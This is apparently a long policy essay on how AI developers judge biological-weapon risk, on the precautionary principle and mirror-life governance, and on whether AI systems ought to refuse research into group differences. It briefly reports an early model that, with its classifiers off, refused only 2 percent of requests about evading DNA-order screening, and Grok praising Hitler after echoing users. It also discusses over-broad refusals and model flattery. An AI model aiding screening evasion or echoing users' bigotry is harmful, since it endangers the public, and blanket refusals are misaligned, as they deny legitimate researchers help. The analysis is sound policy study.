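AI companies have to decide how dangerous a model is before they release it, usually without time for a laboratory trial. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 describes the two thresholds the company uses. A model reaches CB-1 if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. It reaches CB-2 if it could do the work of the experts whose scarcity limits the development of new weapons. Anthropic judged, "with some uncertainty", that Mythos 5.1 had reached CB-1 but not CB-2. In November 2026 it decided that Mythos 5.2 had not reached CB-2 either.

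OpenAI has similar levels, called High and Critical, and its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) lists separate biological tests for each. Fortune (2025) reported in June that the company expected some of its next models to reach High because they might give people with little expertise what it called "novice uplift". Both GPT-6.2 models now have a High rating for biology and chemistry, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026).

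These ratings are judgments and do not measure an effect on real people. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards because it could not rule out that the model would help novices make weapons. A month later, participants in Active Site's trial began using Opus 4 and rival models, and got no clear benefit in completing the core tasks. Anthropic may still have been right to be careful, given how little anyone knew at the time, but a company's announcement that a model has crossed a threshold does not show that a novice using it would succeed.

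The evidence on the higher thresholds comes mostly from small exercises with experts. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Anthropic's account of one in which participants had 16 hours to write a report with Mythos 5.2's help. Graders estimated that reproducing the reports without the model would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for reports written with the earlier Opus 5.5. Of the 32 participants in two scenarios, 27 said they could not have finished in time without Mythos 5.2. But no report has ever scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model tended to overrate the novelty of its ideas.

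The participants' own opinions deserve little weight. In the 2025 trial, people without AI became more confident over time that it would have helped them, while people who had it became less confident that it helped. The low feasibility scores are better evidence that Mythos 5.2 does not replace a rare expert, although they depend on the judgment of a few graders.

OpenAI's evidence is similar. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes an exercise in which two leading pandemic experts tried to get ideas for new biological threats from a version of GPT-6.2 Astra without safeguards. They found that it struggled to combine known concepts creatively. In another test, the model had to carry out weeks of simulated laboratory work on harmless organisms, including recovering from its own mistakes. OpenAI concedes it does not yet know what result on this test should cause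 concern.

### Whether outsiders can check

Mowshowitz agrees that Mythos 5.2 falls short of CB-2 but asks what score would have met that threshold. He argues that without a score fixed in advance, each new model looks like a small step from the last, and he doubts that these methods would reveal a sudden jump before it happened. This criticism is fair, because a company with a commercial interest in releasing a model should not be free to decide, after seeing the results, which results would have prevented the release.

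Publishing everything would not be a good solution. OpenAI withheld the details of its exercise with the pandemic experts because the details might draw attention to dangerous ideas. The best evidence that a model can invent a new threat would be a description of the threat, so the public will always have to trust some claims it can't check. People can trust those claims more easily if someone outside the company has seen the evidence.

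SecureBio's work on GPT-6.2 Astra suggests that such checks are worth having. SecureBio got access to the model three weeks before its release and found no distinct jump in biological ability. But in a test about evading safety screening of DNA orders, an early version with the separate classifiers turned off refused only 2 percent of requests. OpenAI then supplied a new version that refused all of them. Anthropic disclosed no comparable outside assessment of biology and chemistry when it released Mythos 5.1, although it had let outsiders test a nearly final version for other risks. Only three experts gave feedback on how far the model might help with chemical weapons.

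### Novices, trained scientists and states

The evidence suggests that mid-2025 models help complete beginners modestly. Current models give better advice and probably help more, though nobody has measured how much more. Beginners would still need materials and persistence, which AI does little to provide. Anthropic's and OpenAI's ratings mostly concern people with a basic technical background, such as a student who has spent a year in a laboratory. The added risk could be considerably greater for this group, because they can recognize some bad advice and carry out more of the good advice.

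Trained scientists need AI less than novices do, but they can do more with its help. Within their own specialty, AI mainly saves them time, so it may not add much to the chance of an attack. A skilled bacteriologist who knows nothing about viruses could gain more, since laboratory skills partly carry over and AI could provide much of the missing knowledge. Very few scientists want to hurt anyone, but one may be enough to carry out an attack. The FBI concluded that a single scientist mailed the 2001 anthrax letters.

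States already have laboratories and can hire or train specialists, and no public trial has tested how much AI would help a government program. *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) reports a survey of more than 100 national security experts, 70 percent of whom thought that AI meaningfully increases the risk of someone developing a bioweapon, or will increase it within two to three years. They were most worried about AI lowering the barrier for less-skilled actors and states. Their opinion is some evidence, but they had much the same trial results as everyone else. A model that could replace rare specialists would probably help a small state with few of them more than a large state with an established program.

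All of these estimates will also go out of date. The novices in 2025 used models that companies have since replaced several times, and the models in the 2026 expert exercises will soon be outdated too. If a new laboratory trial also took more than a year, its results would probably be published after most people had stopped using the models it tested.

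## Does precaution justify closing a question before harm is shown?

Companies and governments often have to decide how to treat a danger before anyone has measured it, as Anthropic did with Fable 5. Defenders of such decisions often appeal to the *precautionary principle*, the idea that a lack of proof is no reason to wait when a threat is serious enough. They can use it instead of the expected-harm calculation when nobody can defend an estimate of the probability.

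### Weak and strong versions

The philosopher Neil Manson pointed out in 2002 that versions of the precautionary principle specify the same three things: how bad the possible harm must be, how good the evidence for it must be, and what people should then do. Three well-known statements of the principle specify them differently.

| Statement | Harm | Evidence | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rio Declaration (1992) | Serious or irreversible damage | Less than full scientific certainty | Do not cite uncertainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures |
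| Wingspread Statement (1998) | Any threat to health or the environment | Some causes and effects not established | Take precautions, and put the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity |
| World Charter for Nature (1982) | Any potential adverse effect | Effects not fully understood | Do not proceed |

The Rio version is weak because it takes away one excuse for doing nothing but leaves a government free to decide that a measure costs too much. Few would object to it, since people insure their houses without proof that there will be a fire. According to a Cato Institute article, the strong version is not limited to serious or irreversible damage and reverses the burden of proof. The weak version would let an AI company restrict help with virology before anyone had proved that the help was dangerous. The strong version would require the company to refuse our virologist until the virologist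 showed that the answer could do no harm, which would be impossible.

### Sunstein's objection

In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2003) argued that the strong version of the principle is useless because it "leads in no direction at all". Every option, including doing nothing, creates some risk to health or the environment, so a rule against risky options rules out all of them. A government that bans nuclear power may burn more coal. Delaying a new drug until its safety is certain leaves some patients to die of the disease. A ban on virology might likewise stop someone from developing a vaccine. Sunstein thought the principle seems to give clear advice only when people overlook some of the risks.

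Noah Sachs, in *Rescuing the Strong Precautionary Principle from Its Critics*, replies that the strong version shifts the burden of proof, so that firms have to research the hazards of their products before anyone gets hurt, but does not require eliminating all risk. This defense is reasonable where a manufacturer has a product it can test, but it works less well for basic research, because the experiment that would show whether something is safe may be the one the principle forbids.

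In a 2005 book, Sunstein accepted a narrower precautionary rule for catastrophes whose probability nobody can estimate. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner proposed a similar rule a year later.

### Two repairs

Gardiner started from a rule called *maximin*, which tells people to compare the worst outcome of each option and choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Anyone who followed it all the time would never cross a road to meet a friend. But John Rawls had described conditions in which the rule is reasonable, and Gardiner adapted them in his 2006 paper *A Core Precautionary Principle*. People should guard against the worst case when:

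- they have no reliable information about how probable the outcomes are;
- they care relatively little about what they could gain beyond what the cautious option guarantees;
- the other options could lead to outcomes they cannot accept;
- the outcomes they are considering are realistic.

The last condition stops people from justifying any precaution they like by inventing a catastrophe. According to the philosopher Jeroen Hopster, everyone who works on the principle seems to agree on this condition, although they disagree about much else.

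*Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* distinguishes two reasons for paying special attention to the worst case. One is that people who cannot assign sharp probabilities should decide as if the odds were bad. The other is that worse outcomes deserve extra weight even when the probabilities are known. Gardiner's first condition fits the first reason. This matters because a restriction that rests only on ignorance loses its justification as researchers learn more, while one that rests on the extra weight given to a disaster may not.

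Critics doubt that any single rule can capture precaution. *There is no core to precaution* challenges Gardiner's account with several precautionary practices from navigation. It argues that these practices match people's intuitions better and cannot be ranked as weaker or stronger than one another.

Daniel Steel, in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2014), kept Manson's three parts but limited how people may fill them in. If a ban would itself threaten harm as serious and as plausible as the harm it is supposed to prevent, the version of the principle that supports the ban also rules it out. The response should also be proportionate, so a more plausible and severe threat justifies a more drastic measure, and people should prefer the less burdensome of two measures that would both work.

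Steel answers Sunstein fairly well. The strong version of the precautionary principle is paralyzing because it sets the standard of evidence so low that the side effects of every regulation meet it too. Steel would raise the standard until the threat meets it but the side effects do not. In some cases no such standard exists, and then the principle does not support the ban.

Bird flu research, as a whole field, is one of those cases. Natural flu pandemics have killed millions of people, so not understanding the virus is also a realistic danger, and the possible gains are far too large to meet Gardiner's second condition. Precaution might still justify limits on particular experiments. The question of whether anyone can make a living bacterium out of mirror-image molecules is a better candidate for closing completely.

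### Mirror bacteria

Many biological molecules can exist in two mirror-image forms, like a left and a right glove. All known life builds its DNA from right-handed units and its proteins from left-handed ones. In a mirror bacterium, every such molecule would be reversed. Evolution could not produce one from existing life, because all the molecules would have to switch together. Nobody has made one in a laboratory, but *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Glickstein, 2026) estimates that scientists might be able to in 10 to 30 years.

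Building mirror organisms once seemed attractive, and even safe. *From mRNA stabilisation to mirror life* reports that the geneticist George Church and the writer Ed Regis imagined them as a separate industrial biology that would not interact with other life or catch its infections. In 2019 the US National Science Foundation awarded $4 million to a group that wanted to build mirror cells. The main reason for fearing mirror cells now is the same isolation from other life that made them appealing.

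Immune systems recognize invaders largely by the shape of their molecules. In humans and other vertebrates, cells also cut up an invader's proteins and display the pieces, which helps the body produce antibodies. Experiments show that mirror proteins resist this cutting and do not reliably trigger antibodies. Bacteria constantly get through small breaks in the skin and gut, and the immune system normally clears them. If it failed to clear a mirror bacterium, the bacterium could multiply inside the body without any special adaptation to humans. The same could happen in other animals and in plants.

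Outside the body, the viruses that kill ordinary bacteria could not infect mirror bacteria, and many of the microbes that eat bacteria might be unable to digest them. Mirror bacteria would have less to eat than ordinary bacteria, but some nutrients are identical to their mirror images, and some ordinary bacteria already live on those alone.

### The warning of December 2024

In December 2024, 38 scientists set out these dangers in the journal *Science*. They included Church and others who had hoped to create mirror bacteria. Adamala, Agashe and colleagues write in *Confronting the unprecedented risks of mirror life* that most of the group began as skeptics. They concluded they could not rule out lethal infections in a substantial fraction of plant and animal species, including humans.

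"Confronting Risks of Mirror Life" recommended banning research aimed at creating mirror bacteria, even bacteria designed to survive only in a laboratory, because others could later remove the safeguards. It asked funders to say publicly that they would not pay for such work. It also called for steps to prevent the production of a few key precursors, such as a complete mirror genome, and for regular reviews of any controls governments adopt. These recommendations would hold "unless compelling evidence emerges that mirror life would not pose extraordinary dangers".

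Scientists rarely ask for a ban in their own field. In The Scientist's *Mirror Bacteria Research Poses Significant Risks, Dozens of Scientists Warn*, supporters of a ban on mirror bacteria research described themselves as passionate defenders of free research who were making an exception.

### The dissenters

Scientific American's *Creating ‘Mirror Life’ Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn* quotes Andrew Ellington, a molecular biologist who develops synthetic organisms. Ellington expects mirror bacteria to survive poorly because they would compete badly with natural ones. He compares a restriction now to banning the transistor for fear of cybercrime 30 years later, and worries that governments will overreact and stifle useful work.

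The biochemist David Perrin disputes the claim that mirror cells would evade the immune system. In BBC Science Focus' *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*, he points to animal studies in which short chains of mirror amino acids provoked strong immune responses. He also argues that several common antibiotics should work on mirror cells because they do not depend on handedness, and that chemists could fairly easily make mirror versions of others. But computer simulations by the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British policy institute, suggest that few existing antibiotics would be effective. *Danger in the mirror* (Ireland, 2026) reports that the evidence on immune evasion is less certain.

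Even if Perrin is right about hospital patients, the larger worry about ecosystems remains. Doctors can give a patient a new antibiotic, but nobody can treat every forest and wild animal. Ellington's argument that mirror bacteria could not survive in nature addresses this danger more directly. If it is correct, there would be little to fear outside the laboratory.

### Applying the tests to mirror life

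Mirror bacteria easily meet most of Gardiner's conditions. Nobody has a reliable estimate of how likely a disaster is, and the disaster would be unacceptable. The likely gains are small, because the bacteria's most plausible use is making mirror-image drugs, and chemists can already make such molecules without them. Ellington's comparison to the transistor fails on this point, because the transistor had enormous benefits that no other device could provide.

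The only serious dispute is over whether the threat is realistic. The dissenters may have shown that the worst case is less likely than the warning implies, but Gardiner's rule requires only that the scenario be credible. This one has held up under scrutiny by specialists in immunology, ecology and microbiology, several of whom had professional reasons to want it to be false.

Under Steel's test, the worst side effect of a ban might be a secret race between governments. Kalra, Crawford and colleagues warn in *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* (2026) that some governments might pursue mirror life because they think they could control it as a weapon. They advise the United States to work openly with China and to promise not to develop mirror life even if it suspects others are doing so. An open international ban is therefore more likely to pass Steel's test than one agreed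 among a few allies.

A ban on making mirror bacteria would be proportionate, because it would stop very little current work. Cuéllar, Hinderstein and Relman (2025), in *Prevention Beats Nonproliferation*, knew of no researchers trying to create them, although Kalra and colleagues say that some laboratories have stated that they aim to build a mirror cell. A ban on all mirror chemistry would be disproportionate, because it would block useful drugs to prevent a small danger.

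### What official bodies have done

Most decisions since the warning have been recommendations. In February 2025, participants at a conference at Asilomar, California, signed a statement that nobody should create mirror life unless future research convincingly shows that it would not pose severe risks. Meetings followed in Paris and Manchester. Germany's Central Committee on Biological Safety examined the scientists' analysis and supported its main findings, and UNESCO's International Bioethics Committee recommended a precautionary global moratorium.

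Other bodies were more cautious. At a January 2025 meeting chaired by the British government's chief scientific adviser, experts called for an international agreement to monitor research on self-replicating mirror cells and respond case by case. *Circularly polarized luminescence as a contingency assay for ‘mirror life’ bio-hazards* (MacKenzie, Black and Pal, 2026) quotes the minutes, which also acknowledge that bad actors could ignore any such agreement. Britain's main public research funder merely added mirror biology to its guidance on research that people might misuse.

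In February 2026 a Chinese arms control association and the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American nonprofit, jointly called for international frameworks to guard against mirror life. A month later the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Mirror Life* described the risks of mirror molecules as low and those of self-replicating mirror life as extraordinarily high. It recommended that governments define red lines well before anyone can cross them.

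Several funders in the United States have gone further and said they will not pay for research aimed at creating mirror life, and the federal government adopted the same rule in July 2026. But Ireland reported that, as of February, no major scientific body had declared a moratorium. Paul-Enguerrand Fady, a biosecurity expert at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, was disappointed because he considers a ban on work that leads directly to mirror life a simple request. An international working group convened by the Carnegie Endowment is drafting recommendations on where governments could set the limits.

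### Which neighboring research should stay open

Adamala and colleagues want no new restrictions on making mirror proteins and nucleic acids for drugs and research. These molecules last longer in the body because enzymes cannot easily break them down. The researchers also want most work on synthetic cells of normal handedness to continue, since much of it does not lead directly to a mirror bacterium and biologists learn a great deal from it about how life works.

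The hardest case is the mirror ribosome. Every living cell needs ribosomes to assemble its proteins. A mirror ribosome could produce mirror drugs in a test tube, without a living cell, but it would also bring a mirror cell closer. Ting Zhu, a molecular biologist at Westlake University in China, is trying to build one. According to Smithsonian Magazine, Zhu thinks mirror research could lead to enzymes that break down plastics, but warns that some mirror molecules could be toxic or become pollutants. Fady would prefer that nobody made a mirror ribosome, though he could accept it if nobody ever put one into a cell.

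Sebastian Oehm, who signed the 2024 warning and co-founded a company that works on mirror proteins, argues against setting the limit just short of disaster, because anyone who slightly overstepped it would already have put the world at risk. At a 2026 panel, Gérard Escher of the Geneva science diplomacy foundation GESDA preferred clear, narrow red lines to sweeping frameworks (GESDA, *Science Diplomacy Week 2026 Day 1*, 2026). A rule could satisfy both if it restricted a few specific steps, all well short of a living cell. Under such a rule, building the mirror ribosome should probably require a license. A complete ban would be hard to justify while a test-tube version has medical uses and is still far from life.

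The broad categories AI developers use make it hard to tell how they treat mirror life. Anthropic's restrictions on Fable 5 covered molecular design, which might catch some requests about mirror proteins, including those from a chemist working on a drug. Anthropic's higher threshold for biology concerns new weapons. A filter for signs of weapon-making might therefore let through a request from a scientist who wanted to create a mirror bacterium out of curiosity. The models in Esvelt's trial discussed the consequences of mirror bacteria, but that is much safer than helping someone make them.

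A sensible rule for an AI company would draw the line where the scientists did. The system would explain what mirror life is, discuss the evidence about its dangers and help with mirror drugs, but decline to help anyone assemble a self-replicating mirror organism. This rule would hinder few honest scientists, and the company would not have to guess anyone's motives, because the scientists' warning applies no matter who makes the organism.

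### The Asilomar precedent

The 2025 conference took its name and location from biology's best-known research pause. In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter about recombinant DNA, the new technique of joining genes from different organisms. They asked scientists everywhere to postpone two kinds of experiment, while other genetic research continued. The first was giving bacteria genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance that they did not naturally have. The second was inserting DNA from animal viruses, especially ones that cause cancer.

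About 150 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in February 1975 and agreed that most of the postponed work could go ahead, with stricter safeguards for experiments with higher estimated risk. For some experiments, they recommended using bacteria too weakened to survive outside a laboratory. They kept a few of the most dangerous experiments off-limits. The US National Institutes of Health issued guidelines in 1976 and relaxed them over the following years as experience suggested that the early fears had been exaggerated. In 1982, American regulators approved human insulin made by genetically modified bacteria.

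People who oppose restrictions cite Asilomar as a false alarm. James Watson, who helped discover the structure of DNA, signed the 1974 letter and later regretted it. People who favor restrictions cite the same events as proof that scientists can stop before anyone gets hurt, learn more and then resume. The two readings are compatible. The danger was smaller than Berg's group feared, but the general pause delayed a technique that later transformed medicine by only about seven months. Given what anyone knew in 1974, it was reasonable to accept that delay for a chance to think.

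Mirror life is less likely to follow the course of recombinant DNA. After Asilomar, scientists could start with the safest experiments and move on to riskier ones as they learned from the results. Kalra and colleagues warn that containing mirror bacteria might become impossible as soon as the first experiment succeeds. A short pause followed by careful trials would therefore not work. There was also strong pressure to lift the pause on recombinant DNA because it promised benefits that nobody could get another way, whereas hardly anyone needs a mirror bacterium.

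### The cost of being wrong, and how to reopen a question

If the 38 scientists have exaggerated the danger and the world bans mirror bacteria anyway, it loses a possible way to make mirror drugs cheaply, perhaps some insight into why life has its particular handedness, and possibly other benefits nobody can foresee. If the scientists are right and someone creates the bacteria, the damage may be irreversible.

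The risk of irreversible harm does not by itself justify closing a question, because closing it can also cause irreversible harm, such as the death of a patient waiting for a drug. The case for banning mirror bacteria also depends on their benefits being small and available by other means. Most questions in biology don't meet that condition, so mirror life is a poor model for restricting virology or toxicology.

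Governments can, in principle, lift a ban. Researchers could learn a good deal without making anything dangerous, for instance by testing how immune cells respond to mirror molecules or whether antibiotics work on mirror versions of their targets. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience is offering grants for such experiments. If immune systems responded strongly, Perrin's view would become much more plausible. But the British experts also noted that many of the risks will stay unknown unless mirror life exists, so the evidence might never meet the Asilomar signers' demand for a convincing demonstration. Governments could make the ban fairer by saying in advance which results would lead them to reconsider it.

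An automatic expiry date suits many research restrictions, but it would be a mistake here because legislators might let the ban lapse through neglect. A scheduled review that keeps the ban in place unless someone makes the case for lifting it would be safer. The review would work only if some scientists still knew enough to make that case, and researchers could abandon a field as small as mirror biology, as most Americans who studied controlled drinking abandoned theirs. An AI system that refused to discuss mirror life at all would make this problem worse, because it would also turn away the immunologists whose results could show that the ban was unnecessary.

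## Should AI decline research that could lower a group's standing?

Research that compares the innate abilities of racial groups, or of men and women, does its harm through what people come to believe, whereas a mirror bacterium would be dangerous whatever people believed. Suppose a graduate student asks an AI system to test, using public genetic data, whether one ethnic group is innately less intelligent than another. The result would not help anyone build a weapon, but readers might cite it as a reason to treat the group worse. Under Scanlon's principle, a state may not restrict speech on those grounds, but the principle does not settle whether a scientist should do the research or whether an AI company should help.

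### Kitcher's argument

The best-known argument against research that could lower a group's standing comes from the philosopher Philip Kitcher, who published it in 1997 and developed it in *Science, Truth, and Democracy* (2001). He starts from John Stuart Mill, whom defenders of free inquiry usually cite. On Kitcher's reading, Mill valued free discussion mainly because it helps people choose and pursue their own idea of a good life. Mill's reasons therefore count, he argues, against research that makes this harder for people who already have fewer chances.

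Kitcher imagines a society in which one group is worse off than others, partly because people used to think its members were naturally unfit for certain roles. Most people now reject that belief in public, but traces of it remain. Scientists then propose to test it. Kitcher argues that they should not if five conditions hold. Two of these make up a *political asymmetry*, an imbalance in what the possible results would do:

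- (a) Evidence that seems to support the old belief would partly revive it, while evidence against it would do little to remove what is left of it.
- (b) If the belief became widespread again, the group's lives would get worse, because governments would cut programs that help its members and people would openly treat them as inferior. Unless the remaining prejudice shrinks, the research will not noticeably improve their lives.

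The other three make up an *epistemic asymmetry*, an imbalance in how people judge the evidence:

- (c) People tend to give the old belief more credence than the evidence warrants.
- (d) The research will probably be indecisive, so that a careful assessment would put the probability of the belief at about 0.5.
- (e) The bias is so strong that most people will treat this indecisive evidence as near proof.

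Kitcher argues that the research probably won't settle whether the old belief is true, and that people will act as if it had. He does not need to assume that the belief is false.

### A numerical example

Suppose people in some country used to believe that northerners were naturally bad at engineering. A state program now trains northern engineers, and legislators would end it if they became at least 90 percent sure that the old belief was true. Scientists propose a large study that has a 5 percent chance of clearly supporting the belief, a 15 percent chance of clearly refuting it, and an 80 percent chance of leaving its probability at about 50 percent. Careful legislators would keep the program after an indecisive result, but legislators who misread that result as making the belief 95 percent certain would end it.

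Say that losing the program and facing revived prejudice would cost northerners 100 units of well-being. A clear refutation would gain them only 5, because few people would change their minds. The expected effect of the study on northerners is then:

0.85 × (−100) + 0.15 × 5 = −84.25

The table shows what happens without one or both of the asymmetries.

| | People read indecisive evidence correctly | People take it as near proof |
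|---|---|---|
| A refutation gains 5 | −4.25 | −84.25 |
| A refutation gains 100 | +10 | −70 |

With these invented figures, the study would slightly harm northerners even if everyone read it correctly, because bad news hurts them more than good news helps them. But about 95 percent of the expected harm comes from the misreading.

Kitcher derives a duty from this calculation by adding the moral premise that people should not undertake projects they can expect to harm those who are already worse off. He accepts that scientists may also have a duty to seek the truth, but he doubts that it could outweigh the duty to avoid such harm when the research is unlikely to yield knowledge and leaves much room for error.

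### Whether the conditions hold

Kitcher thinks the epistemic asymmetry has good historical support. Since the nineteenth century, scientists have repeatedly claimed to find a biological basis for inequality, and many people have accepted these claims until painstaking work exposed their flaws. Janet Kourany, another philosopher, gives examples about women in her chapter of *Science and the Production of Ignorance* (Kourany and Carrier, 2020). Seventeenth-century scholars thought women's brains too "cold" and "soft" for rigorous thought, and some late nineteenth-century scientists warned that study would shrivel women's ovaries.

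His evidence for the political asymmetry is weaker. He observes that books defending natural inequality usually outsell the replies, and that the replies don't produce widespread enthusiasm for spending more on equality. He concedes that establishing these two conditions would take detailed sociological work.

One objection is that the same argument would have justified silencing Galileo and Darwin. Kitcher replies that both men contradicted what almost everyone around them believed, so people were biased against their conclusions. Researchers who claim innate racial differences may contradict most of their colleagues, but many people outside universities are already inclined to agree with them.

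### Why Kitcher opposes a ban

Kitcher concluded that scientists ought not to pursue research that meets all five conditions, but that governments ought not to ban it. He thought a ban would do the same kind of damage as the research, and probably more. If a white child asked why nobody was allowed to study racial differences in IQ, a plausible-sounding answer would be that everyone knows what the studies would find. He expected withdrawing public funds to backfire in the same way, and suspected that even essays like his own might.

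In his 2001 book, Kitcher called demanding a ban on research that could lower a group's standing an "illegitimate" step, but critics sometimes miss this. *The Ethics of Inquiry and Engagement* says he thinks such research should be "prohibited", and Mercer, in *Why Scholars Won't Research Group Differences*, describes him as undecided about government bans.

Kitcher was also pessimistic about self-restraint, because scientists drawn to the subject will usually find reasons to think the conditions do not apply to them. This makes his argument hard to act on. He suggested studying when open debate works and when it fails, which became part of his larger project of well-ordered science.

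### Kourany's case for formal limits

Kourany goes further, arguing in *Should Some Knowledge Be Forbidden?* (2016) and the later chapter that freedom of research should give way when it conflicts with other people's right to equality. She points to limits scientists already accept. Since 1974, American review boards have been able to reject studies that endanger their participants. A 1993 law made public funding for medical research depend on including women and minorities. After the mousepox experiment and others like it, journal editors agreed that they might refuse some papers, and a 2004 report recommended reviewing risky biology before it begins.

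Kourany proposes similar arrangements for the social sciences, with guidelines for weighing harms against benefits and a national advisory board that could include advocates for racial, ethnic and gender groups. She answers the objection that a pandemic would be far worse than discouragement by arguing that claims of inferiority have held back most of the population for centuries, so the total harm may be as great.

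Some of her evidence comes from experiments in which women who heard that genes explain women's lower achievement in mathematics then did worse on mathematics tests. Later research casts some doubt on related effects. In 2018 Paulette Flore and colleagues studied more than 2,000 Dutch secondary students and found that reminding girls of the stereotype that girls are worse at mathematics had no overall effect on their scores. If such effects are small, the case for limits depends more on changes in policy and public attitudes, which are harder to measure.

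Kourany's precedents also differ from her proposal. The rules on participants and on medical trials govern how scientists do research without ruling out any question. The biology rules restrict some research because its results could give someone the means to kill. A board that rejected studies because of what readers might believe would be doing something new, and critics could easily portray it as hiding the truth.

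Victor (2013), in *Scientific Research and Human Rights*, argues that this worry also counts against Kitcher's own view. People who suspect a cover-up will do so whether a government bans the research or scientists merely frown on it. If the suspicion rules out bans, it should rule out informal discouragement too, and a legal limit at least gives vulnerable groups some protection. Victor draws on American civil rights law, under which an employer needs a good justification for a rule that falls much harder on one protected group, even if nobody intended to discriminate. He accepts Kitcher's five conditions but rejects his conclusion about bans. His argument is strong against public campaigns to discourage a line of research, but weaker against a scientist quietly choosing another topic, since nobody sees anything that looks like suppression.

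### What the critics deny

**Condition (a), that refutations change little,** does not always hold. From 1969 the psychologist Arthur Jensen argued that genes probably explained part of the gap in average IQ between black and white Americans. James Flynn, who disagreed, wrote in Cato Unbound's *Arthur Jensen and John Stuart Mill* (2007) that arguing against Jensen led him to study IQ trends over time. He found that average scores had risen between generations far too fast for genetic change to be the cause, which weakened the case for treating IQ gaps as fixed by biology. Kourany replies that Flynn counts what the debate produced and ignores what the same researchers might have achieved on other subjects. Researchers can also study how scores change over time without comparing races. *Human Cognitive Diversity* (2024) recommends a similar shift, toward research that captures the full range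 of human thinking.

**Condition (b)** in Kitcher's argument is that the belief would make lives worse. Mercer thinks most people respond to the individual in front of them, so their beliefs about group averages have little effect on how they behave. Even if he is right about personal dealings, the condition also covers legislators' decisions about programs for whole groups.

The philosopher Nathan Cofnas argues that avoiding research on group differences also does harm. In *Research on group differences in intelligence* (2020), he warns that policies may fail if they wrongly assume that the environment explains every gap. Meisenberg (2019), in *Should Cognitive Differences Research Be Forbidden?*, likewise denies that knowledge of such differences is always more harmful than false belief. Tezuka (2026), in *The Equality Paradox*, argues that people could use the research to oppose prejudice.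 But governments can find out whether a policy works by testing it. A randomized trial can show whether tutoring raises scores even if nobody knows why the scores differed. A genetic cause also would not show that nothing could be done, since poor eyesight is partly genetic and glasses correct it.

**Condition (d) is that the evidence will be indecisive.** Cofnas expected scientists to identify many of the genetic variants behind individual differences in intelligence very soon, and thought these variants might explain some group differences. According to Inside Higher Ed (2020), the editors who published Cofnas's paper felt they had to answer several criticisms, including one of its assumption that genetics and neuroscience would come together within "several years".

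Finding the variants would not be enough, however, as the geneticist Richard Lewontin explained in 1970. Suppose a farmer plants two handfuls of mixed seed from the same sack, one in rich soil and one in poor soil. The height differences within each plot are entirely genetic, because the plants share the same soil, but the difference between the plots is entirely due to the soil. Similarly, genes could explain much of the variation within each of two human groups and none of the gap between them.

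Hicks's *Pernicious diversity, neutrality, and right values* describes a 2023 consensus report in which supporters and critics of behavioral genetics all agreed that researchers do not yet have methods for drawing valid conclusions about group differences in complex traits of this kind. The psychologist Eric Turkheimer, in Cato Unbound's *Race and IQ* (2007), goes further, arguing that the important questions here are theoretical and philosophical, so data alone could not answer them. He thinks researchers should be free to ask these questions but deserve "vigorous disapprobation". On present evidence, condition (d) is the best supported of the five.

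**Conditions (c) and (e), that people will overrate the evidence.** Eigi (2012), in *Two Millian Arguments*, offers a remedy for bias from the philosopher Helen Longino, who holds that scientists become objective by criticizing one another, which exposes assumptions that individuals might miss. A community does this well if it has public venues for criticism, shares standards for judging it, changes its views in response, and treats its members as intellectual equals. Diversity also helps. When most primatologists were men, they concentrated on aggression between males, and women who entered the field noticed a wider range of behavior. Eigi concludes that scientists can reject the claims of a field that ignores its critics without restricting anyone's speech.

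This could correct bias among scientists, but Kitcher's conditions also concern voters and legislators, who don't take part in peer review. Hicks objects on different grounds, arguing that closed-mindedness is not the main thing wrong with racist science. Hicks would not ban such research but would have funders and journals demand a stronger case for it the more harm they can foresee.

**Whether abstaining would help.** As Eigi recounts, the philosophers Robert Talisse and Scott Aikin argued in 2007 that if conscientious scientists leave the field, they abandon it to people who already believe in innate inferiority. This argument is compatible with all five conditions, but if it is right, abstaining would protect no one. Kitcher answered that in some cases nobody would take up the work, and that in others conscientious scientists could still criticize whatever appeared. That is a fair answer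 as long as they keep up the skills needed to criticize it.

### Whether an AI refusal resembles a ban

A scientist who abstains knows the field and gives up one project, whereas an AI company writes a rule in advance for millions of people, most of whom have no plans to do research. Legally, the company's refusal is closer to the scientist's abstention than to a ban, because it forbids nothing. But Kitcher opposed bans because of the message they send, and in that respect a refusal is much more like a ban. A user who asks about race and intelligence and gets a flat refusal may conclude that the company is hiding the answer, and can post a screenshot to persuade others.

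A broad refusal would also turn away people whose work Kitcher's argument does not apply to. A hospital that checks whether black patients wait longer for pain relief is comparing racial groups, but it is not asking whether the patients are naturally inferior. Neither is an economist who measures a gap in test scores without claiming that it is innate.

An AI system can also explain why a result is indecisive, which neither a ban nor a scientist's silence can do. In the example of the northern engineers, most of the harm came from people who mistook an indecisive result for proof, and a clear explanation works directly against that mistake. But the system has to give the same explanation to a user who hopes for a different one, and AI models have a known tendency to flatter their users.

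### What developers' rules say

Some developers' published rules favor explanation over refusal. The February 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how the company's models should behave, said that a model should not refuse to engage with a topic only because it is sensitive. It also asked the model to give competing views attention in proportion to the evidence for them. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for Claude asks the model to present several perspectives where experts lack an empirical or moral consensus, and to state clear evidence plainly even if some people will not like it. It lists access to information and the protection of vulnerable groups among the things Claude should weigh.

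Giving views attention in proportion to the evidence for them addresses Kitcher's problem better than giving them equal time. If a model presented an unsupported claim about genes and a well-supported criticism of it as two sides of a debate, readers might think the claim much stronger than it is.

An AI system can give bad answers even when its rules are good. In July 2025 xAI published instructions telling its chatbot Grok not to avoid politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. Within days Grok was praising Hitler on the social network X, and xAI removed that instruction. The company later blamed other, outdated instructions that had led Grok to echo the posts of the users it was answering. A system that repeats what its audience already believes adds to the bias that Kitcher described.

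### Cheap analyses of public genetic data

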